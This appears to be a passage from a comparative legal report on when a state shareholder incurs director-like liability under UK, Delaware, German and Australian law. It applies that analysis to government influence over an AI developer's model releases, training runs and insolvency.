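Section 8 contains a narrower exception for proceedings about a state's membership of a company. The company must be a UK company or be run from the UK, and must have at least one member that is not a state, so the exception does not apply if states own every share. The proceedings must be between the state and the company or its other members. The exception suits a claim in the company's name for breach of duty, but it fits wrongful trading less well because the liquidator brings that claim in their own name.

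A sovereign wealth fund with its own legal personality has less protection than the state that owns it. It is immune only for what it does when exercising sovereign authority, and only if the state would have been immune too. Investing in a shipbuilder would rarely count as exercising that authority.

These exceptions determine only whether the court can hear the case. A judgment creditor generally cannot seize a foreign state's property in the UK without the state's written consent, unless the state is using the property for commercial purposes. Embassy buildings are therefore protected from seizure, and so is money belonging to the state's central bank. The state's shares in the shipbuilder may be the easiest asset to seize, but they would be worth nothing after an insolvent liquidation.

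## Companies incorporated in the United States, Germany and Australia

If the shipbuilder were a Delaware corporation, a British minister who told its board how to vote would not owe it the general duties in the Companies Act, which apply only to companies registered under UK legislation. For other companies, English courts usually apply the law of the place of incorporation to decide who counts as a director and what duties that person owes. Neither section 251 nor its exemption for ministers would apply.

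### The law of the place of incorporation

A corporation takes its internal rules from the state that created it, wherever it does business. American lawyers call this the internal affairs doctrine. Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law* traces the states' role to the early republic, when a legislature had to pass a separate law to create each corporation and set out its powers. General statutes later replaced those laws. The casebook also cites a study by Robert Daines, who found that private companies incorporate in either their home state or Delaware.

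Most of the leading AI developers are American. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, are Delaware corporations run from California, so a government with a nominee on one of their boards needs advice on Delaware law first. Their British subsidiaries are UK companies, however, and section 251 applies as usual to a minister who instructs a subsidiary's board.

UK law can still apply if a foreign company becomes insolvent. An English court can wind up a foreign company that has a sufficient connection with England, and in *Re Howard Holdings* (1998) the High Court held that the wrongful trading rules can then apply to its directors. If the Delaware shipbuilder's only yard were on the Tyne, a liquidator might use the Insolvency Act's definition of a shadow director against the minister, though the minister could rely on the Act's exemptions.

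### Control below 50 per cent in Delaware

Delaware has no statutory category of shadow director. Its judges ask whether a stockholder controls the company. According to Troutman Pepper (2021), stockholders owe fiduciary duties only if they are controllers, meaning they hold more than half of the shares or exercise "actual control" with fewer. A minority holder has actual control if its voting and managerial power leaves it "no differently situated than if it had majority voting control".

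The power to control a company does not make a shareholder a controller if it doesn't use that power. *Starr International Co. v. Federal Reserve Bank* (2012), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, reviews the Delaware cases, which show that the percentage held matters less than what happens in the boardroom. In *Kahn v Lynch*, Alcatel held 43 per cent of a company and had managers on its board. One of them told the other directors: "We are 43 percent owner. You have to do what we tell you." They gave way, and the court held that Alcatel was a controller. In *Western National*, a holder with 46 per cent was not a controller, because it employed none of the eight directors and had not interfered in the board's work. In *Superior Vision*, a holder with 44 per cent did not become a controller by using a contractual right to block a dividend.

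The department with 40 per cent of the shipbuilder and three nominees on a board of nine might or might not be a controlling stockholder. It looks like the stockholder in *Western National* if the other six directors make up their own minds, and like Alcatel if its nominees announce what the government wants and the six give in because of who is asking.

Judges have sometimes found control with much smaller shareholdings. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) gives the example of *Guth v Loft* (1939), in which Charles Guth, a company's president and chairman, controlled it with about 11 per cent of its stock. *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (2025) describes a long disagreement between judges who weigh every source of influence and judges who think a small holding can rarely amount to control. Pollman and Will (2025) object that the broader approach confuses two sets of duties, because it can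 treat a director or officer with a tiny stake as a "controlling stockholder".

In 2025 the Delaware legislature sided with the narrower school. Faegre Drinker's *Avoiding Enhanced Scrutiny of Transactions Involving Controlling Stockholders* summarises the new definition in section 144 of the state's corporation law. A controlling stockholder must have, alone or with its affiliates and associates:

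- a majority of the votes;
- a right to bring about the election of directors who hold a majority of the board's votes; or
- at least a third of the votes and the power to exercise managerial authority over the business, which together are equivalent to a majority.

This definition may not apply in every case. A group of professors argue that it covers only the statute's "safe harbors", which protect certain conflicted transactions from challenge, and that the older case law on control still applies elsewhere. In *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025), a critic calls that claim "jaw-dropping". A government that holds 30 per cent of the votes and chooses the chair is safe if the critic is right, but might not be if the professors are.

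A controller's main duty is loyalty, and most claims concern deals from which the controller gained something that the other stockholders did not. If a controlling government's navy bought two frigates from the shipbuilder at a low price, the government might have to prove the deal was fair. It could avoid this through a safe harbor, for instance by leaving the decision to a committee of independent directors.

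An instruction to "keep trading" would be harder to challenge in Delaware than in England. Delaware has no close equivalent of wrongful trading. In *Trenwick* (2006), its Court of Chancery also refused to recognise a separate claim for "deepening insolvency", the loss that creditors suffer when an insolvent company carries on. A claimant would have to prove that the government had been disloyal to the company, and a sincere but hopeless rescue attempt is poor evidence of disloyalty.

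### The rescue of AIG

The best-known American case on a public lender accused of controlling a company arose from the financial crisis. American International Group (AIG), a large insurer, had sold protection on debt securities, many of them linked to risky mortgages. As house prices fell, its customers demanded cash as security for what it might owe them. By the summer of 2008, AIG had handed over nearly $15 billion and was running short of cash.

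On 16 September, the day after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central banking system, offered AIG an $85 billion loan. The initial interest rate was 14.5 per cent, and the government would receive about 80 per cent of the company. Starr International, AIG's largest shareholder, later alleged that the bank told the board this was "the only proposal you're going to get". The board accepted. Two days later AIG had a new chief executive, Edward Liddy, whom Starr described as under the New York Fed's control.

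Starr sued in November 2011. Delaware's three-year time limit had already ruled out a claim about the original loan, so Starr challenged three later events.

The first was a transaction in November 2008. Maiden Lane III, a new company that the New York Fed and AIG funded, bought about $62 billion of securities from AIG's customers at full face value. Starr said many of these customers would have settled for less, and that the New York Fed had used AIG's money for a "backdoor bailout" of banks. The New York Fed was also to receive two thirds of any remaining profit.

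The second event concerned the government's shares. AIG had issued preferred shares carrying 79.9 per cent of the votes to a trust for the US Treasury, and the trust was supposed to exchange them for common stock. But AIG's charter allowed only 5 billion common shares, and 3 billion were already issued or reserved. The remaining 2 billion would have given the trust only 40 per cent of the common stock. In June 2009 the common shareholders voted against creating more. At the same meeting, AIG proposed combining every 20 existing shares into one, which would cut the 3 billion to 150 million and leave plenty of room for the exchange. The trust could vote on that proposal, and its votes were enough to pass it. The third event was the exchange itself, in January 2011.

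### Why the New York Fed did not control AIG

Judge Engelmayer dismissed the claim in 2012, before trial. The directors who accepted the loan had joined the board before the crisis, and Starr had not alleged that any of them was beholden to the New York Fed. They had accepted harsh terms from the only rescuer available. The judge said that, by Starr's reasoning, a loan shark would control every small business that needed its money.

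The New York Fed held no AIG shares in November 2008, and a lender does not normally owe its borrower fiduciary duties. It had a team working inside AIG, but the judge treated the team's approvals as the use of consent rights in the loan agreement. Starr had not alleged that the New York Fed threatened to call in the loan if the board rejected Maiden Lane III. By June 2009 the trust did control AIG, but the judge held that the New York Fed did not control the trust. Two of the three trustees had past ties to the bank, but the trust agreement gave the trustees full discretion over their votes, described the bank's views as "nonbinding" and barred the trustees from electing the bank's recent officials to AIG's board.

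The reasoning about the loan is persuasive and close to what the Australian judges said in *Buzzle*. The reasoning about the trust relies heavily on a document that the New York Fed's side had designed. The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that evidence later emerged in a parallel lawsuit that one of the New York Fed's outside lawyers had written about finding a way for the trust to take control of AIG "without shareholder votes". That note does not prove that anyone told the trustees how to vote, but it suggests that a judge who had heard the evidence might have examined the arrangement more closely.

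An English court would instead have asked whether AIG's directors were accustomed to following the New York Fed's instructions. Starr would not have needed to show that the New York Fed owned any AIG shares. Starr's best evidence would have been the team inside AIG, especially if the team had chosen between courses of action and not just approved or refused them.

### Why federal law displaced Delaware law

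Starr lost its appeal on a different ground. In *Starr International Co., Inc. v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York* (2014), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that Delaware's fiduciary duties did not apply to the rescue, so it did not decide whether the New York Fed had controlled AIG.

Federal judges can displace state law where a case involves "uniquely federal interests" and state law would significantly conflict with them. The New York Fed, a fiscal agent of the United States, could lend to AIG only in "unusual and exigent circumstances", after finding that a failure to lend would harm the economy. If it had also been AIG's fiduciary under Delaware law, it would have had to put the interests of AIG and its shareholders first. It might then have had to refuse to pay AIG's customers in full, even if those customers' collapse would have brought down other banks. The judges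 held that the New York Fed's public duty prevailed over Delaware fiduciary law, and they did not create a federal fiduciary duty to replace the Delaware one.

Starr also argued that the New York Fed could not rely on its statutory powers because it had exceeded them. The court did not decide whether the Fed had done so, because state law would not apply either way. This is more generous than the UK's statutory-function exemption, which a minister risks losing by going beyond a power.

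The US Supreme Court refused to review the decision, i-law reported. Stempel (2014) reported that Starr's lawyer, David Boies, had described it as settling only a "narrow issue" that did not affect Starr's separate constitutional claims. Those claims partly succeeded in 2015, when another federal court held that the government had no power to demand AIG's shares in return for the loan. The court awarded Starr nothing, because without the rescue the shares would have been worthless. In 2017 an appeal court held that the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had already declined to sue.

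Law & Liberty's *Starr in Chambers* called the 2012 ruling right but said it raised "very troublesome questions" about the rule of law. The worry is understandable, because a private investor that rescued AIG on the same terms could not have defended itself by citing the national interest.

### The limits of the Starr defence

The appeal judges confined their holding to "this suit" and stressed that the New York Fed had acted at the height of a crisis. They also cited *Kimbell Foods*, in which the Supreme Court applied state commercial law to federal lending programmes because it did not obstruct them. A department that took a stake in a company outside a crisis, as some proposals for AI companies envisage, would have to identify a federal purpose that duties under Delaware law would frustrate, and wanting a good return on the shares would be unlikely to be enough.

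But the department would have another defence, sovereign immunity, because a claimant can sue the United States only where Congress has consented. The Federal Reserve banks lack that defence because Congress has expressly allowed people to sue them.

A foreign government cannot rely on a federal purpose. If the UK controlled a Delaware company, its first defence in an American court would be the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act. Running a shipbuilder would probably fall within that Act's exception for commercial activity, which is much like the one in the UK's State Immunity Act.

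Securities law creates a separate risk. Under section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act 1934, a person who controls a company that breaks the Act's rules, for example by misleading investors, can also be liable. The controller is not liable if it acted in good faith and did not induce the breach. The Act generally exempts US federal departments, but its definition of a "person" includes governments, so a foreign ministry that controls a listed American company may not be exempt.

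### Germany: the state as a controlling enterprise

A German stock corporation has a management board, which runs the company on its own responsibility, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. A state's nominees normally sit on the supervisory board, which has no general power to give the managers orders.

Germany's Stock Corporation Act concentrates on influence. Section 17 treats a company as dependent if another enterprise can exercise a controlling influence over it, directly or indirectly. Unlike in Delaware, the enterprise need not have exercised that influence. Under section 311, the controlling enterprise may not use its influence to make the company do something that harms the company, unless it compensates the company. If it has neither paid compensation nor granted a legal right to it by the end of the financial year, it is liable for the loss under section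 317, unless a conscientious manager of an independent company would have done the same thing.

Suppose the German state controls a shipbuilder in Kiel and gets its managers to keep a yard open for a year at a cost of €30 million. If an independent company would have closed the yard, the state owes the shipbuilder €30 million. One harmful measure is enough, so a claimant does not have to prove that the board habitually obeyed. The state may lawfully pursue its policy if it compensates the shipbuilder for the loss.

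All this depends on whether a state can be an "enterprise". Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered this question in the *VEBA/Gelsenberg* case. In March 1974 the federal government told the European Commission that it intended to buy a majority of the energy company Gelsenberg. The government already owned a large part of another energy company, VEBA, which later absorbed Gelsenberg. Some of Gelsenberg's former shareholders wanted cash for their shares rather than shares in VEBA. They had a right to choose cash only if VEBA was itself a dependent company.

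In 1977 the court decided the main points of principle in the shareholders' favour. It held that the Federal Republic could be a controlling enterprise and could control VEBA with less than half of the shares. The European Commission had already described the state's holding, which it put at 40 per cent, as "controlling" because the other shares were so widely dispersed. The German federal government (1979) later told parliament the same about its 43.75 per cent stake. Many small shareholders do not vote, and if the holders of only 80 per cent of the shares take part in a meeting, a 43.75 per cent stake carries almost 55 per cent of the votes.

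German law regulates controlling enterprises because a shareholder with other business interests may sacrifice the company to them. A state may do the same for political aims. The court relied on this reasoning in 1997, in a case about Lower Saxony's stake in Volkswagen, when it held that a public body can be an enterprise even if it controls only one company. In *Starr*, by contrast, the American judges saw the New York Fed's public responsibilities as a reason not to apply company law.

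A German government that wants to give binding orders should be cautious about choosing a stock corporation. In the opening essay of *Der Staat als Aktionär* (Kalss, Fleischer and Vogt, eds., 2019), Vogt treats the decision to use a private company as a decision about how the state will steer and control an activity.

During Germany's bank rescues in 2008, parliament created a rescue fund and passed an Act to help it acquire shares quickly. In 2009 it added section 7d to the Act, which exempted the fund, the Federal Republic and bodies connected with them from the Stock Corporation Act's provisions on controlling enterprises. Rules on employees' seats on the supervisory board continued to apply. Like article 17 of the Northern Rock order, section 7d protects the state because it is the state, regardless of how it words its messages.

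The Act is still in force under a new name, which Lexmea's *Wirtschaftsstabilisierungsbeschleunigungsgesetz* gives in full, and it now refers to "funds" in the plural. Before relying on section 7d, an adviser should check its current wording and which fund and companies it covers. The fund's own statute, which juris publishes, also prevents claimants from seizing the fund's assets to enforce a judgment, although they can sue it in its own name in Frankfurt.

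Section 7d probably leaves two other claims open. Under section 117 of the Stock Corporation Act, anyone who deliberately uses their influence to get a member of either board to harm the company is liable, whether or not they control the company. German judges also recognise de facto managers, but private pressure on the appointed managers is not enough, and the person must generally have acted for the company in its dealings with outsiders.

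### Australia: instructions or wishes

Australia's test is the closest to the UK's but is wider. Under section 9AC of the Corporations Act 2001, a "director" includes a person who has no valid appointment if the directors are accustomed to act in accordance with that person's "instructions or wishes". When Hobson wrote in 1998, the statute still referred to "directions or instructions", as the UK's does. A minister who never instructs a board, but whose known wishes it always follows, is therefore at greater risk of being treated as a director in Australia than in the UK.

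The Act has no general exemption for ministers, but it protects people who give advice in a professional capacity or as part of a "business relationship" with the directors or the company. The business relationship category would help a department that lends money to the shipbuilder or buys ships from it. It would be less useful to a minister who has no commercial dealings with the company and tells it what would be good for the region.

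Directors can also become liable sooner, because the liquidator does not have to prove that liquidation had become unavoidable. As Hobson explains, a director is liable for insolvent trading if the company takes on a debt while insolvent and the director knows, or ought to know, of reasonable grounds to suspect the insolvency. A director has a defence if there were reasonable grounds to expect that the company was solvent, or if the director took all reasonable steps to prevent the debt. Since 2017 a further defence has protected directors who are pursuing a plan reasonably likely to produce a better result than immediate insolvency. A government that had committed money to a rescue might well rely on this defence.

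Australian law is clearer than UK law on whether these rules bind the Crown. Section 5A of the Corporations Act applies most of Chapter 5, which includes insolvent trading, to the Crown in right of the Commonwealth and of each state, although nobody can prosecute the Crown for an offence under the Act. A liquidator with evidence that a department ran a failed company can therefore skip much of the argument about whether the law binds the Crown, which an English trial would have to address first.

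Section 5A of the Corporations Act does not mention the chapter on directors' general duties, so a claimant would have to show that parliament intended those duties to bind the Crown. This may be easier than in England, because in *Bropho v Western Australia* (1990) the High Court of Australia relaxed the presumption that statutes do not bind the Crown. State parliaments can also exclude parts of the Act for companies they own, so an adviser should read the legislation that set up the company as well as the general law.

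### Should a controlling government owe fiduciary duties?

Ernest Lim, a company lawyer at the National University of Singapore, thinks most of these rules address the wrong problem. In *The Government Controlling Shareholder as a Fiduciary*, he argues that company law was designed to stop managers from cheating shareholders and majority shareholders from oppressing minorities. A government that uses a state-owned company for party advantage may do neither, but it harms the public, for whom it is supposed to hold the shares.

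Lim would therefore make a controlling government a fiduciary. It would have to do what it honestly believed was best for the public, and keep out of conflicts of interest that nobody had authorised. If the government held its shares through an agency or a holding company, that body would owe duties both to the government and in the public interest. UKGI and its subsidiaries would have to consider this. Lim's main example is climate change, where a government might breach its duties by ignoring climate risks when managing its investments.

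His proposal would be a large change in the UK, where shareholders can generally vote as they please. He considers three objections:

- **The public has no single interest.** A duty to everyone would pull the government in several directions. Lim replies that fiduciaries do not need to have only one class of beneficiary, or beneficiaries who all want the same thing.
- **Administrative law already does the job.** Ministers must use their powers for proper purposes and take account of what is relevant. Lim answers that a court will not necessarily be willing to review what a government does as a shareholder.
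- **Shareholders already have remedies**, such as derivative claims and petitions for unfair prejudice. Lim points out that these compensate the company or its members and do nothing for the public.

The last two replies are good. The first is less convincing because a judge would still have to decide what the public interest required. A minister choosing between a shipyard's jobs and the taxpayer's money has no equivalent of the trust deed that a trustee with several beneficiaries must follow. In *Tito v Waddell*, the English judge refused to enforce governmental obligations of that kind as a trust.

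Lim's duty would also do little for a company's creditors or its private shareholders. A minister who honestly kept the northern yard open for the sake of the town would have complied with the duty, however much the shipbuilder lost. German law makes the state pay for that loss. Lim's proposal is better suited to a minister who keeps the yard open to win a by-election.

### The four systems compared

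| Law | Who is liable | Can this include the state? | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | A person whose directions or instructions the board is accustomed to follow | Yes on the ordinary test, but it is unsettled how far the legislation binds the Crown | Ministers' guidance and advice; instructions under a statutory function |
| Delaware | A stockholder with a majority of votes, or with fewer votes and actual control | Yes in principle | Federal law displaced the duties in the AIG rescue |
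| Germany | An enterprise that can exercise a controlling influence and causes uncompensated harm | Yes, since *VEBA/Gelsenberg* | The stabilisation law, for rescues it covers |
| Australia | A person whose instructions or wishes the board is accustomed to follow | Yes for insolvent trading; less certain for the general duties | Professional and business advice, but no general exemption for ministers |

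## Choosing how to steer an AI company through its board

No leading American AI developer had announced a government nominee on its board by early December 2026. But the US president has said he would like the public to own part of these companies, and the UK government already owns small stakes in several British ones. A state that buys shares in an AI developer will probably want to influence the company's decisions, most obviously whether to release a powerful model, and will have to choose how to do so.

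### What governments own and what they have only discussed

On 5 June 2026 President Trump told reporters that AI companies might hand over "pieces" of themselves to make the American public their partner. Axios' *Trump* (2026) put the stakes industry supporters had in mind at 1 to 5 per cent. Three days before Trump's remarks, Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill that would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time 50 per cent tax in shares. According to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026), the bill would give the public voting rights and board representation. A fund with half the votes and several directors could easily be a controlling stockholder under Delaware law.

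In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* valued the stake at about $42.6 billion and reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share to a public fund. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and reported that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. According to The Decoder, the two sides had set no terms, so it was unclear whether the government would get a board seat. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) cited a Reuters source who said that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake.

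Neither company had announced a government shareholding by early December. Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares to the public, and filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the regulator on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from an earlier version that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share. Together with the employees, they can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which will take charge once enough founders have left. A government with 5 per cent of such a company would own a very valuable stake but have hardly any say in choosing its directors.

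The US government has mostly accepted that position elsewhere. In August 2025 it agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. Iqbal (2026), in *When the State Joins the Cap Table*, notes that the government took no board seat or special information rights, and agreed to generally vote with Intel's board. US Steel, by contrast, gave the White House a "golden share", which lets the government veto plant closures and some other decisions. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, thought it unclear whether officials would want the same from AI companies.

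The UK's Sovereign AI Unit invests through a venture capital fund. UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* puts the fund's size at over £600 million and its usual investment at £1 million to £10 million. On 11 November, Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) announced that the fund and the state-owned British Business Bank had both backed Fractile, a chip designer that investors valued at over £5 billion. At that valuation, £10 million buys at most 0.2 per cent of the company. Twelve days later, the fund invested in the defence company Agon jointly with the government's national security fund, according to Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026).

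Neither announcement mentions a board seat. When the fund launched in April, Bristows' *State capital meets supercomputing* said it was not yet clear what terms the fund would seek. Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* reports that the fund can take a right of first refusal when a company next raises money. This right lets the fund buy more shares but gives it no control over what the company does.

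In *Sovereign AI Fund*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Narayan (2026) explains that ministers set the fund's mission, budget and appetite for risk, while a committee chooses the companies. In a second answer the same day, Narayan said that a government-owned company, British Technology Investments Ltd, buys the shares and that its board may decide exceptional cases. The shareholder is therefore a company with a small stake, so neither the ministerial exemption nor the parent-company exemption would cover instructions its staff gave on its behalf.

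The Agon investment shows why an adviser should check which legal entity invests through each fund. According to the government web page *British Technology Investments Ltd*, the same company also invests through the national security fund. Agon's two public investors may therefore be one legal person, in which case a liquidator who wanted to add their instructions together would not need the difficult argument that both act for a single Crown. An adviser should also check which minister now controls the company, because in May Narayan answered for the science department, but by November the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade were announcing the fund's investments.

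### Six interventions at one developer

These holdings are too small to test the rules, so the example here is imaginary. An AI developer incorporated in the UK has nine directors, each with one vote. The Secretary of State has chosen three of them and owns 30 per cent of the shares. Founders and private investors own the rest. Three seats out of nine is a strong presence for a minority shareholder. The British Business Bank, which the state owns outright, had only one shareholder representative on its board of nine when it issued its *Candidate Information Pack*.

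With a 30 per cent stake, the Secretary of State can block a special resolution but needs other shareholders' support to pass an ordinary resolution or authorise the nominees to follow instructions.

The developer plans to release a new model next month, but the government's safety testers want more time. The minister writes to the chair, advising the board to wait three weeks, and the board agrees. The ministerial exemption covers advice, so the letter does not make the minister a shadow director, and a series of such letters would not do so even if the board always followed them. The directors must still believe that waiting is right for the company. This is easier if the company's articles make safe development one of its purposes, but any developer has commercial reasons not to release a model that might cause serious harm.

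A sterner letter would be harder to defend. In late June 2026 OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, and Tom's Hardware reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had warned Altman not to release it without approval. If a British minister gave that warning without statutory power to do so, a court would probably treat it as an instruction and count it towards a pattern of obedience.

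An official might email the three nominees instead of the chair and tell them to vote against the release. This is an instruction, and no exemption covers it. Nominees who simply obey breach section 173. The department does not become a shadow director, because it controls only three of the nine votes, but those votes can still decide the outcome. If the other six directors split four to two in favour of release, the nominees defeat it by five votes to four. The two directors who voted with them made their own decisions, so the department has won without controlling a governing majority. The company could sue the nominees for losses caused by the delay. To recover from the official, it would need something more, such as proof of dishonest assistance. The official could have avoided all this by sending the nominees the testers' evidence and letting them decide.

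If the department instead emails instructions to the whole board every Friday for a year, and all nine directors comply, it is very likely to be a shadow director. The emails specify which customers may use the model, how much computing power to spend on safety tests and whom to put in charge of security. If the department told the board to turn down a £40 million contract with a foreign customer, it could be liable for the lost profit, but not for a failed data centre that it never mentioned.

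A claim against the department is more likely here than at a company the state owns outright, because the private shareholders hold 70 per cent of the votes. They can replace the directors, and the new board can sue while the company is still solvent. The department's main defence would be that the general duties do not bind the Crown.

A consent right would give the department some of the same control with much less risk. The department could negotiate a shareholders' agreement in which the company promises not to release any model above a set level of computing power without the Secretary of State's written consent. Refusing consent is the act of a shareholder, like Mr Naggar's approvals in *Smithton*. The directors can keep the company's promise without breaching section 173.

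The definition of "release" matters because software companies release something almost every week. If it includes minor updates, officials will be approving the developer's ordinary business, which begins to resemble *Antico*. Officials should also avoid rewriting the launch plan or choosing the price as a condition of consent.

The minister now wants to halt a training run, the process, often months long, in which a developer builds a model by running data through thousands of chips. If an Act clearly covered the order, a direction under it would fall within the statutory-function exemption. The order would bind the whole company, so the nominees would have no dilemma. But such an Act is hard to find. The 2025 steel legislation is a useful template but covers only steelmakers. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers make orders about risks that arise from particular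 acquisitions, which might help if a hostile buyer had just taken a stake. Export controls can stop a model or its technical details from leaving the country, but they are not designed to stop a developer from training one at home. If Parliament did create a suitable power, the developer could seek judicial review, in which a court decides whether the minister used the power lawfully. Parliament would also have to settle in the Act who pays for the idle chips.

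Finally, the developer runs out of money. The finance director reports that insolvent liquidation is unavoidable, and the minister orders the board to keep trading for three months to finish the model. An order given without a statutory power is not exempt, but the state's liability depends on whether the board was already in the habit of obeying the department. If this is the department's first instruction, there is no such habit, and the claim for wrongful trading is against the appointed directors. If the order follows a year of Friday emails, the state is already a shadow director and could face the claim too, provided the Insolvency Act binds the Crown.

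The sum would be hard to calculate. Suppose the developer spends £90 million on chips and salaries in those three months, all of it on credit. If the model is worthless, the developer's net deficiency rises by £90 million. If the liquidator can sell the finished model for £50 million more than the unfinished one would have fetched, the increase is only £40 million. A model can lose most of its value when a rival releases a better one, so each side would need an expert to value the half-trained model on a particular day.

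| Intervention | Who acts | Likely status | Exemption | Exposure | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter advising a delayed release | Minister | Not a shadow director | Ministerial | Very little | High, if it is really advice |
| Telling three nominees to vote against release | Official | Not a shadow director while the other six think for themselves | None | Nominees' breach of duty; dishonest assistance in a bad case | Fairly high |
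| Weekly instructions that the whole board follows | Department | Shadow director | None without a statutory power | Losses that the instructions cause | High on status, low on whether the duties bind the Crown |
| Refusing consent under the shareholders' agreement | Secretary of State, as shareholder | Neither a shadow nor a de facto director | Not needed | Little, unless officials start managing releases | Fairly high |
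| Direction to halt a training run | Minister | Not a shadow director | Statutory-function | Judicial review and any compensation under the Act | High, if the Act covers the order |
| Order to keep trading while insolvent | Minister | Shadow director only if the board was already accustomed to obey | None without a statutory power | Some or all of the increase in net deficiency | Low |

### Speed, secrecy and accountability

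A telephone call to a nominee takes five minutes. A letter of advice takes a day or two, most of it spent with lawyers. A consent right takes weeks to negotiate, but once agreed it is the fastest tool, because the developer cannot release the model until the minister replies. Parliament passed the steel Act in a day, but the threat to the blast furnaces was already obvious. Ministers would struggle to get Parliament recalled over a worrying test result in a model due for release within days. They would have more time if the problem appeared during a training run, which may have months left.

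Speaking privately to the nominees is also the easiest of the six interventions to hide. The other six directors and the investors who own 70 per cent of the company may never hear of it. Existing law controls it less well than the other five interventions, because most of the legal risk falls on the nominees.

Formal instructions can be private. The steel Act does not require ministers to publish their directions, and shareholders' agreements are normally private, whereas a minister can quickly publish a letter of advice. Some state-owned companies have, however, published agreements about their relationship with government. HM Treasury's *Framework Document* (2026) sets out how the Treasury, UKGI and the National Wealth Fund deal with one another. In British Business Bank's *Shareholder Relationship Framework Document*, the Secretary of State undertakes to ensure the bank's operational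 independence. The department could publish a similar document for the developer, listing who may contact the directors and on what subjects.

Accountability depends on whether the company can tell who made the decision. American export controls made two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unavailable worldwide for most of June 2026. The government needed no shares or board seat to do this. The order was drastic, but Anthropic knew who had issued it, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it. The founders of the imaginary developer could not do the same after losing a board vote by five to four. They would see three directors vote against them but might never learn that an official had told those directors how to vote.

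Owning shares also affects what ministers want. If a three-week delay took £2 billion off the developer's value, the state's 30 per cent stake would lose £600 million. Axios made a similar point about OpenAI, that a stake would give the government a vested interest in whether to limit a model's release. *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (Axios, 2026) uses the example of a 2 per cent holding in a $3 trillion company, worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. A shareholding could therefore make ministers less willing to delay a dangerous model, whichever channel they use. Iqbal recommends deciding, before the state invests, how it will separate and record its decisions as regulator, customer and shareholder. In the developer's case, the officials who look after the shares would not make the decision about safety tests.

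An adviser would probably recommend that the government negotiate a narrow right to consent to major releases, publish its advice on everything else and leave its nominees free to vote as they think best. The consent right has to be part of the original investment, because the developer has little reason to agree to it after receiving the money. The government should not try to halt a training run until an Act gives it the power to do so.

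### Records that would show misuse

Several ordinary records would show whether a government was using one channel as cover for another:

- Drafts of the minister's letters. If an official wrote "the release must not go ahead" and a lawyer changed it to "we advise against", with a note that the minister still expected compliance, the ministerial exemption would be in serious trouble.
- Messages to the nominees in the days before board meetings, set beside the minutes. Three nominees who always vote together may simply agree. It looks different if an email with the answer arrived each time on the evening before.
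- The department's file of consent requests. Refusals that refer to the safety tests fit the agreement. A consent that depends on hiring a particular supplier does not.
- Telephone logs and text messages from any period when a statutory direction was in force, which would show whether officials were asking for things outside the direction.

The best evidence that a government is directing a small start-up may come from records unrelated to the board. The UK Sovereign AI Fund offers the companies it backs fast visas, contracts worth up to £10 million and up to a million hours on the government's AI chips. If a company rejected a minister's advice and lost its computing time a month later, and the allocation records showed no other reason, that would suggest the advice had been an order backed by a penalty.

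The fund's own papers could also be useful. Narayan told Parliament that the investment committee reports its decisions to the board of British Technology Investments every month. If a report showed that the committee had reversed an investment after a call from the minister's office, ministers would have gone beyond the role he described.

### Does the law favour informal guidance over open instruction?

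There is a good argument that the law encourages governments to steer boards less openly. A minister with no statutory power has no exemption when writing "I direct the board to delay" but has one when writing "I would encourage the board to delay", so any competent lawyer will suggest the second wording. The state is also safer instructing three nominees in private than sending the same order to all nine directors, even though founders, investors and MPs could more easily see and challenge the order to all nine. A minister gains nothing by being open, since under *Deverell* an open instruction counts as much as a secret one.

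The usual reply is that a government may give open orders whenever it has a statutory power to do so. To get that power, it must persuade Parliament to create it and must accept any limits Parliament attaches. On this view, the law rightly discourages only unauthorised commands. If Parliament would refuse ministers a power to halt training runs, ministers should not be able to get the same result by sending weekly emails to a frightened board.

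That reply is mostly right, but it works better for steelworks than for software. A dispute about a software release may be over in a week, long before ministers can get a Bill drafted. Parliament will not pass an Act for every start-up in which the state holds less than 1 per cent. A standing power over all large developers would avoid the delay, but it would have to cover risks that nobody has yet identified, and MPs have good reason to be wary of a power that wide. Legislation also does nothing about ministers speaking privately to nominees who are a minority of the board, for which the state does not need an exemption.

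Company law may also have little effect on how ministers behave. In June 2026 the same American administration made an informal request to OpenAI and imposed a formal order on Anthropic. It had no directors at either company, so fear of being treated as one cannot explain the difference. Informal requests are quick, the government can easily deny making them, and a company that needs its goodwill will usually comply. In the Post Office papers, the lawyers who told Tom Cooper how to handle the vote were worried about judicial independence and appearances. The best evidence that company law does influence ministers is Northern Rock, where the Treasury was plainly worried about becoming a shadow director, but it responded by making a published order.

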